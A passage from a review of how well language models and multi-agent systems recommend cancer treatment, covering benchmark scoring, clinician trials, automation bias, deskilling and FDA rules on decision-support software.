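In the second task, one model writes the whole meeting, including every speaker's contributions and the conclusion. Fourteen models were tested, five of them proprietary, and their conclusions were scored on how closely they matched the board's. A score of 2 means that the plan would lead to a meaningfully different course of treatment, and a 3 means that the main direction is right but one substantial part is missing or wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 shared the top score of 2.78. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 2.53, barely above the 2.52 scored by Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model.

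### How far to trust the scores

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave all of these marks, and nobody has checked them against clinicians' marks. Three doctors reviewed 15 of the cases and rated every case summary and every extracted conclusion as faithful to the meeting. This supports the accuracy of the reference material, but it does not show that the marking was accurate or that the boards were right.

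The marking scheme penalises departures from the board's recorded conclusion, which is the only standard markers may use. They must count an extra decision as an alteration, "not added value". The same applies to doubts that the board did not express. If a board forgot to ask about a patient's frailty and the model recommended assessing it before surgery, the model would probably lose at least one point. A minor addition that fits the board's plan can still earn a 4, but a well-founded objection to the plan could score 1.

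Li, Ge and colleagues do not report a second board's score on the same cases, so nobody can yet tell how far 2.78 is from expert performance. The recorded meetings are also unusual. Half of the discussions lasted 17 minutes or more, several times as long as those in the British studies, and hospitals that publish their meetings probably choose instructive cases.

Li, Ge and colleagues found that models which wrote longer discussions tended to match the boards better, which they take as support for extended discussion. But stronger models may simply write more. The trend also had exceptions, as Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the top score with about 2,800 tokens per case, while Qwen3.8-Max used about 11,300 and scored 2.57.

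Training on the recordings raised a very small model's score from 1.58 to 1.67, and then to 1.86 after the researchers rewarded conclusions that resembled the boards'. The first gain came almost entirely because the model gave fewer unusable answers, each of which scored 1. A model trained to match the boards' conclusions may learn their mistakes along with their good judgement.

### Several copies of one model

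When one model writes every specialist's part in a single pass, the opinions are not independent. Multi-agent systems give each role to a separate copy of the model, which sometimes receives only that role's part of the record. Each copy writes an opinion, then reads the others' opinions and replies. After a few rounds, the copies vote, or another copy acting as chair writes the recommendation.

A simulated board is meant to let one copy of the model catch another's mistake, as the radiation oncologist caught the surplus radiotherapy. How much this helps depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose five advisers each choose correctly between two treatments 88% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98.6% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the majority is right 88% of the time, no better than a single adviser.

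Human specialists share textbooks and habits but trained in different fields, whereas copies of one model have had identical training. Giving each copy a role description adds no medical knowledge. If the surgeon and oncologist agents both misread the cancer's stage, they will agree, and a doctor may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The best-known favourable result comes from gynaecological cancer. *Multidisciplinary large language model agent teams for precision oncology* tested teams of agents on 1,056 questions about 182 cases. A team of five DeepSeek-R1 agents scored highest, at 98.26 out of 100. Konzmann and colleagues reported a score of about 88% for single agents. The teams gained most on the harder questions.

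The improvement is almost exactly what five advisers with unrelated errors would achieve by voting, which is surprising because the agents were five copies of one model. They also discussed their answers, so voting alone may not explain the gain. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and these covered staging, complications and follow-up as well as treatment. High scores on them don't show that the agents would agree with a board on a disputed case. DeepSeek-R1, simulating a whole panel in one prompt, matched the most common sarcoma plan in only one case out of five.

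Broader tests have been less favourable. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single models and with older methods on several kinds of medical task. Teams helped with some tasks but did not consistently beat a strong single model. Li, Ge and colleagues point out that no real team had discussed those tasks either.

### Breast cancer and brain tumours

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) compared seven set-ups using the records of 72 patients at a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 at each stage of the disease. The simplest set-up was a single model without tools. In the more elaborate ones, a coordinating agent assigned drug treatment, radiotherapy, surgery and further tests to separate agents, all of which could search the medical literature. Some versions also had an agent that checked the facts.

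Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 0.594 out of 1, in a set-up that let it create its own specialist agents. Search tools and greater freedom improved the plans in some set-ups and made them worse in others. An oncologist who reviewed answers from one of the best systems found incorrect and missing recommendations, outdated claims and overconfidence.

Each answer gained points for good elements and lost points for bad ones, so a score of 0.594 does not mean that 59% of the plans were right. Another of the tested models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the marking criteria after seeing what the patients' doctors had decided, so the criteria may favour their clinic's habits.

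These agents divided the work rather than arguing over a trade-off. A surgery agent and a radiotherapy agent can each write a sound section of a plan, but the coordinating agent still has to decide what to do if the patient can't tolerate both treatments. Almeida and colleagues also describe EvoMDT, a five-agent system tested on the records of 405 patients with lung, breast or liver cancer or lymphoma. Its answers were about as good as physicians', but that comparison doesn't show whether five agents did better than one would have.

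In *TumorBoard*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of teamwork in a system that plans care for people with brain tumours. They compared the system with simpler versions that used the same underlying model and generated the same total amount of text, since a team could otherwise score higher just by generating more text. Some of the 360 test cases came from public data, and experts wrote the rest for the study. Specialists had agreed on the acceptable actions for each case in advance. The main score, F1, is highest when a plan includes all of those actions and no others.

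| Version | Score (F1, 0 to 1) | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.612 | 14.2% |
| Single agent with document search | 0.659 | 11.3% |
| Single agent that plans and criticises its plan | 0.694 | 9.1% |
| Team of agents in free conversation | 0.708 | 8.7% |
| Team with structured messages | 0.741 | 6.8% |
| Full system, with a safety check | 0.772 | 3.9% |

A team of agents in free conversation scored only 0.014 higher than the single agent that critiqued its own answers. The gains were larger when each agent had to attach evidence to every claim, and when a safety check could block a recommendation or defer it to a human. Most of the improvement over a good single agent therefore seems to come from record-keeping and checks, with only a little from the agents' roles.

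The published figures are not entirely consistent. The system without its safety check has a harmful recommendation rate of 6.8% in one comparison and 11.7% in another. The listed cost is also 0.43 for the self-critical agent but 0.72 for the free conversation, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested how far one agent's error would spread. When they made one specialist agent submit a confident false claim, the other agents only partly limited its effect, and the full system's score fell from 0.772 to 0.697 while harmful recommendations rose from 3.9% to 6.1%.

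In another test, the researchers deleted a decisive finding from the record. The system deferred its recommendation in 84.2% of these cases and made a harmful one in 5.8%. This is encouraging, since single models in the Rome study of womb cancer often failed to ask for a missing fact. However, the safety check also increased unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points. Someone would have to decide how many delayed decisions to accept for each harmful recommendation avoided, which is another trade-off that medical knowledge alone does not settle.

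### A seat for the patient

Some developers have added agents that play a nurse, a psychologist or a patient advocate. If the summary mentions the constructed patient's wife, an advocate agent could stop the others from ignoring her. But the agent would have to invent how he would value a life in which he could no longer look after her. In one of Basu's experiments, which used only one case, a second pass by an ethics reviewer did not change how far GPT-5.2 adjusted its advice to the patient's stated wishes.

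A simulated board could instead leave w unspecified and report that surgery is better if the man values life with lasting breathlessness at more than about 0.59 of life in full health, and chemoradiation if he values it less. His doctor could then discuss the choice with him in plain language, starting with what he would need to be able to do at home.

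## What happens when clinicians and boards use the models

A model's plan reaches the patient through a clinician, who can correct it, ignore it or repeat its mistakes. The case for using models with a clinician in charge depends on clinicians catching more of the models' errors than they adopt, and on models catching some of the clinicians' errors. Researchers have begun to measure how often each happens, mostly by giving written cases to general physicians and less often in working clinics.

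### Trials with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) ran a trial that tested decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have several reasonable answers. They give the example of a 2 cm lung nodule. An immediate biopsy may be right for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may be enough for one who does not have long to live.

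Researchers randomly assigned 92 American physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to five written cases, which revealed information in stages. Expert panels wrote the marking criteria, and the graders did not know who had used the model. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also scored 6.2 points higher on questions that depended on the particular patient, so the model evidently did not distract them from the patient's circumstances.

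Physicians using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model gave physicians a "time out" to think again, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the advice. The marking may also have raised the GPT-4 group's scores, because graders gave points for every reasonable suggestion and took none away for wrong ones, which would have rewarded a physician for copying a long list from the model. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a press release from one of the hospitals involved, reports that graders saw potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 5.3% of the others, but that potential for severe harm was almost the same in both groups.

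An earlier trial on diagnosis found much less benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians in the same way. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than this second group. The physicians with access may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out.

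In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. That comparison rests on only 25 answers by the model, and the confidence interval runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer trial had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with a model's help, whether it gave its opinion before or after they did, but the pair did not clearly beat the model alone.

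### Which errors each side corrects

A doctor and a model can help each other only when one is right and the other is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded enough detail to count those cases in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

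The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA corrected the physicians much more often than it misled them, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting its answer every time. They were right in 31 of the decisions that CORA got wrong, but wrong in 67 that it got right. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have reached 94%.

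CORA's sources did not reliably show physicians when it was wrong. Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and harder questions may have produced both the misleading sources and the physicians' doubts. Still, a doctor who checks a plan by reading its references could be reassured by a genuine but irrelevant one.

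| Study | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, calculated from their counts |

The physicians did not measurably improve on the model's own score in any of the three experiments. But these experiments leave out the main thing a clinician could add, because everything relevant is in the written case and nobody has a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. A doctor who knew that the constructed patient looks after his wife could improve on a model's plan for him, but an exam question would never test this. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review for surgeons, calls such studies indirect evidence for the same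 reason. The studies do show that doctors are not reliable judges of a model's medical reasoning when both have read the same text.

### Advice that is deliberately wrong

Strong models make few errors on written cases, so researchers who study automation bias often add errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

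Physicians offered flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. Only three cases contained errors, so if the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

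The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than if they had worked alone. Other research suggests that flawed advice can have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below its starting level. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. A treatment plan for a rare cancer is hard to check, especially for a junior doctor preparing the case.

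Warnings help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot, and the traffic light won't warn physicians about a mistake that all the models tend to make, such as treating an unconfirmed lymph node as cancerous.

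Planted errors also exaggerate how often doctors see bad advice. Two studies of pathologists using image software, rather than language models, show how much the balance between help and harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Over 560 assessments, the software's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 correct ones. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the errors larger.

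*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which eight pathologists read the same cases with and without lung cancer software, four weeks apart. With the software, they corrected 9.1% of their readings and made 0.6% worse. The software was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. In 12 of the 120 readings in which it was wrong, by a strict definition, the pathologist adopted its error.

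The pathology trial provides randomised evidence from oncology, but only on reading slides. There is no randomised evidence yet on doctors using a language model to plan cancer treatment. *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes a trial, registered by a hospital in Guangzhou, China, that assigns 40 junior clinicians to write tumour board reports with or without a model. The trial should show whether the model makes reports faster to write and more accurate, but not whether it would change a full board's decision.

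### The tumour board in Mainz

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports how a board in Mainz, Germany, tried two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on 17 of its own patients. The models produced advice on each patient before the board's weekly discussion. Both ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and saw the models' advice only after reaching a decision.

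The ethics committee had insisted on this order so that the models would not steer the decision. It also allowed the board to change a recommendation only if a model had raised something the members had overlooked or misjudged. The board did so in one of 17 cases (6%, confidence interval 0% to 29%), adding a follow-up examination. The researchers calculate that a study would need about 240 patients to establish whether one model improves recommendations more often than the other.

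The models were weak at planning treatment. Gemma-3-12b gave the same first-choice treatment as the board in 35% of cases, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 41%. Board members marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b and 17% of those of gpt-oss-20b, but thought it could improve the decision in 30% and 23% of ratings, respectively. The models mistook a diagnostic examination under anaesthetic for an attempt to remove the tumour, and used the non-existent word "pulmocarcinoma". Their advice sometimes did not account for earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents.

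gpt-oss-20b gave few curative plans, but it never recommended palliative care. For the seven patients without a curative plan, it recommended more tests, often a PET-CT scan (a whole-body scan that shows active tumour). Board members complained that it didn't say what to do once the result arrived. This is less alarming than undertreatment, but the delay could still harm a patient with a growing tumour in the throat.

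These models were chosen for their size, and much stronger ones exist, so the rates of agreement and hazard are weak evidence of how the models a hospital could use now would perform. The order of events is more informative. The members had already committed themselves to a decision when they saw the models' advice, so automation bias could hardly affect it. This commitment may also have made them reluctant to change the decision, and the ethics committee's rule did not allow them to switch to a plan that was simply better. Each discussion of the models' advice took a few minutes, which is acceptable for 17 patients but would double the length of a typical British discussion.

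ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* is more optimistic. It reports two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed more often when they had support from AI. Fewer errors would be a gain, but closer agreement is harder to interpret, because people who have read the same advice tend to agree whether or not the advice is right.

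### Watson for Oncology

Before they had large language models, hospitals in several countries bought IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options for each patient. It went on sale in the 2010s, and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the options Watson rated acceptable included the choice of the hospital's tumor board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, after the board had reconsidered the cases where it had first disagreed with Watson. At a hospital in China, agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer, for which local doctors used different drugs and guidelines.

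In 2018, the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations. In one test case, the system recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding. IBM later withdrew the product. The agreement rates had been a fairly good guide to how closely a hospital's habits resembled those in New York, but not to how bad the worst recommendations would be, and nobody had shown that patients lived longer when doctors used the system. A system that nearly always repeats the board's choice also gives the board little reason to consult it, so a high agreement rate did not mean that doctors would find the advice useful.

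### Urgent care by video

General medicine has more experience with models in daily use. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, patients of a virtual urgent care clinic answer questions in a chat before a video visit with a physician. If the system's confidence is high enough, it shows the physician a diagnosis and suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared this advice with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms.

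The AI and the treating physicians agreed in 57% of visits. Other physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67%. They rated the AI's recommendations as better in 21% of visits and the treating physicians' as better in 11%. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the sample excluded every visit in which the system's confidence was low, so the comparison favours the AI to some degree.

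Nobody recorded whether the physicians had read the AI's advice. If they had, they rejected or overlooked good suggestions in up to a fifth of visits. If they hadn't, the study compares two independent opinions and doesn't show how people respond to a model. Either way, the AI was better at picking up warning signs and following guidelines, while the physicians were better at adapting to new information during the conversation. This is roughly what one would expect if a model's main weakness is missing context.

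### A trial that followed the patients

Only one of the language model studies described here measured what happened to patients afterwards. It comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Penda's AI Consult runs GPT-4o inside the medical record. It checks the notes as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. The clinician does not have to request the advice and can ignore it.

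An earlier evaluation by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. All the clinicians surveyed said it improved their care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, decided whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

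Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted differences probably have opposite signs because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did.

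The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so its results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Their plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better with the tool, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each. Most of these patients had infections and other complaints that often clear up by themselves, so a better plan may have made no difference within two weeks. The consequences of a cancer plan are larger and take years to appear. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high grade for a treatment plan as a sign that the patient will do better.

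The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which provide the most direct evidence of how a clinician in charge responds to a model's warning. It rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those involved advice it had rated safe and appropriate, so failing to follow good warnings fully was a far bigger problem than following bad ones. However, the panel had not met the patients, and some clinicians may have had reasons they did not write down.

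Individual patients can still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a murmur in a baby through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinical officer credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, though detecting the murmur required a physical examination, whatever prompted it.

Doctors elsewhere have also acted independently of a model, or ignored it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used before specialist appointments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and their tests, diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it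 is equally good evidence that the chatbot did not correct them. In the Boston study of AMIE, by contrast, clinicians often said that AMIE's transcript had changed what they did.

### Preparing cases for the board

Many hospitals may first use models to prepare cases for meetings rather than to recommend treatment. Somebody has to summarize each patient's case, often from scattered notes, scans and laboratory systems. Older text-processing software already helped with this. Konzmann and colleagues cite studies of prostate cancer in which such a tool significantly shortened preparation and the clinicians who used it were satisfied.

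Oncotimia, a product of the Spanish company Bahía Software, uses a language model to fill in the form for a lung cancer board. Company staff tested it with six models, each of which completed the form for ten invented patients (Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*). The best model filled in 80% of the fields correctly and the worst 72%, and most took about 20 seconds. Another model had written the patients' histories, using one real record as a template, and real notes are likely to be messier.

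At 80% accuracy, one field in five is wrong or missing, and the evaluation doesn't separate trivial fields from vital ones. Some mistakes would also affect later fields. For example, the form asks for the area treated and the dates of past radiotherapy only if an earlier answer records that the patient has had any. If the model wrongly records that there was none, the board won't see these details. In one *OpenTumorBoard* meeting, such details prevented a dangerous second course of radiotherapy.

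The form also determines which context reaches the board. It has fields for comorbidities, ECOG performance status and any treatment the patient has refused, but the published list has none for frailty, travel or people who depend on the patient. Even if Oncotimia filled in every field correctly, the form would not mention the constructed patient's wife.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers described a more ambitious system, the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, in which several agents search a patient's record and write the summary for a board that interprets genetic tests. The researchers used a language model to compare the summaries with material from real board discussions. The summaries contained 94% of the most important facts if partial matches counted, and 84% under stricter scoring.

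*The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a similar tool that radiation oncologists have used in routine work. It automatically sends clinicians summaries of their patients and suggests clinical trials. In a survey after one month, clinicians said it left them better prepared and more aware of each patient's context, particularly when covering for a colleague. They also reported occasional inaccuracies and poor trial matches. Neither this study nor the Oncotimia and Microsoft evaluations followed patients' outcomes.

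An error in a model-written case summary reaches every specialist on the board at once, and most of them have no other source. Preparation therefore carries its own risk, though it seems safer than advice because the board still decides. A surgeon may object if a model recommends the wrong operation, but nobody in the room may know that the model is wrong when it writes that the patient has never had radiotherapy. A study at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that the person who checks the draft won't always catch such errors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors there edited model-written discharge summaries less than human-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the model-written summaries.

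Asking a model what is missing carries less of this risk, because a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss and a correct one can prevent a decision from being postponed. The Mainz researchers thought their models helped most with this task. In their hospital, a doctor already checks every submission for completeness before the meeting, and a model could point out a missing scan or an inconsistency while there is still time to fix it. It could also flag missing information about the patient's home life, if instructed to look for it.

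### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with the model's advice on the screen, but doctors could also gradually lose the skills they need when the model is unavailable or wrong. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced such software. In examinations done without it, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

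The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, and such a skill may fade faster than the ability to plan treatment. The concern that language models will erode clinicians' skills is still mostly a prediction. Agweyu and colleagues raise it about AI Consult and call for research into which designs would build skills and which would erode them. Their three-month trial was too short to find out.

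On a tumour board, skill is most likely to erode in preparing cases. Junior doctors learn which details change a plan by summarising patient records themselves, and they may not learn this by approving a model's drafts. They could then be less able to notice errors in the model's summaries when that later becomes their job. Hospitals could have trainees prepare some cases unaided and compare their version with the model's, or have boards decide before they see any advice, as in Mainz. Both would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

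## Who should decide, according to clinicians, patients and regulators

Oncologists who speak publicly about language models mostly want the model to advise and a clinician to decide. American and European rules also favour this arrangement, but neither requires a tumour board to check the model's advice or makes clear how carefully the clinician must check it.

### What clinicians and patients want

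At the 2026 World Conference on Lung Cancer, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist and a surgeon discussed AI in their specialties. All three agreed that clinicians remain responsible for decisions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026). No AI tool is yet approved to determine a lung cancer patient's treatment. The article also points out that a hospital can correct an automated process but can't undo a dose of radiation.

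Mihaela Aldea, a medical oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, wants doctors to check that their patient resembles the people whose data was used to develop an AI test. Aldea was talking about software that predicts which drug will work. The check is harder for a general-purpose language model, which was not developed on data from a defined group of patients, but a hospital can still ask whether studies of the model included people as old and ill as its own patients.

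A panel from American cancer practices and technology companies expressed a similar view, reported in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026). Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology practises in a rural area and now sees cancers she once rarely treated. She uses OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, but would never let an AI agent place orders for her. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network wants to be able to trace how a tool reached its recommendation. He also wants an agent to ask for a biomarker result it can't find instead of treating the result as negative.

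Samyukta Mullangi, who works for OpenEvidence, was more open to letting AI act alone. She suggested valuable, low-risk tasks, such as daily check-ins that clinics lack the staff to make, or adjusting drug doses under a fixed protocol. Indurlal worried even about these, because the clinician would still be liable if an agent failed to pass on a serious symptom. The speakers were a small invited group, mostly in senior posts, so their agreement doesn't show what the average oncologist or board member thinks.

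Patients are already using models, whether or not their doctors want them to. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, in which about one in three US adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year. One in five of those users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. The poll figures cover only the use of AI for information, so they don't show how many people would accept a treatment plan from a model.

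Flinn also describes Peter Yang, whose mother has had breast cancer three times and may have it again. Yang expected AI to be most useful for researching the disease, but it helped his family more with finding out which referrals she needed and whom to call. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas who is now dealing with prostate cancer, used ChatGPT to challenge his doctor's suggestion to wait after a biopsy had not confirmed cancer. He gave it his scan reports and a chart of where the samples came from, and its response was that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area.

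One success does not show how often such advice is right. Blakely told the panel about a patient who refused an iron preparation after a chatbot warned of a complication that she had never seen in practice. In both cases the patient used the model to question a doctor rather than to replace one.

### Professional guidance

The European Society for Medical Oncology published its *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* online in October 2025. Twenty experts worked on it between November 2024 and February 2025, using a literature review and a Delphi process, in which participants answer questions in rounds until they reach enough agreement. The guidance distinguishes between models for clinicians, models for patients and systems that run in the background, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*.

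ESMO's president, Fabrice André, described the guidance as "upholding clinical responsibility" in The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice*. The experts met before OpenAI released GPT-5, so they could not have considered results like those from Split. That matters for judging what models can do, but much less for the principle that a clinician should answer for the decision.

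### What American law allows

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size. Two FDA officials explained the new version in March (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

Software is exempt from FDA regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from the body. It must work with medical information such as discharge summaries and guidelines, it must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. Software that names a single treatment fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the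 device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate.

For a model that plans cancer treatment, and that meets the conditions in every other respect, the guidance implies the following:

| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
| Lists or ranks several treatments | Not a device |
| Names one treatment when only one is appropriate | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
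| Names one treatment when several are appropriate | Regulated device |
| Analyses the patient's scans | Regulated device |

The officials' closest example is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, taking into account comorbidities, age and preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. The same software becomes a regulated device if it also analyses the patient's PET scans.

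For the constructed patient, surgery and chemoradiation may both be defensible. A model could avoid regulation if it ranked the two, but not if it named only chemoradiation. The rule therefore encourages developers to show doctors the alternatives when they matter most. However, somebody first has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a model that fails to account for a comorbidity or a dependent wife may be wrong about this too.

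The exemption also favours software that observes the patient least. A model can read a radiologist's report without being regulated as a device, but a model that reads the scan itself fails the first condition, as does software that interprets continuous readings from a wearable sensor. Stricter regulation of these interpretations is reasonable because a doctor may be unable to check them. But it gives developers who want to avoid regulation an incentive to keep their models dependent on other people's written notes and reports.

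To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that software identify the information it needs and show which patient information it has and which is missing. This would help with missing context if models reliably detected the gaps. The condition concerns what the developer intends professionals to be able to do, not how well they do it, and the physicians who checked CORA's sources sometimes did so badly.

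The FDA is considering separate rules for generative AI, which includes language models, and published a discussion paper for comment in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The paper suggests assessing risk on two dimensions, which Covington (2026) summarises as what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and what happens if somebody relies on a wrong answer. A cancer treatment plan would presumably rank high on the second dimension even if the software only gave advice.

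The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants the assessment of consequences to account for whether a qualified human reviews the output. That would be reasonable if reviewers caught most errors, and the trials of clinicians using models suggest that the FDA should ask for evidence that they do instead of assuming it.

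None of this is law yet. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for everything in it. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Regulators are still discussing how to assess such tools, yet Mullangi says that nearly 65% of US physicians already use one of them, OpenEvidence, which answers about two million queries a day.

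### The European timetable

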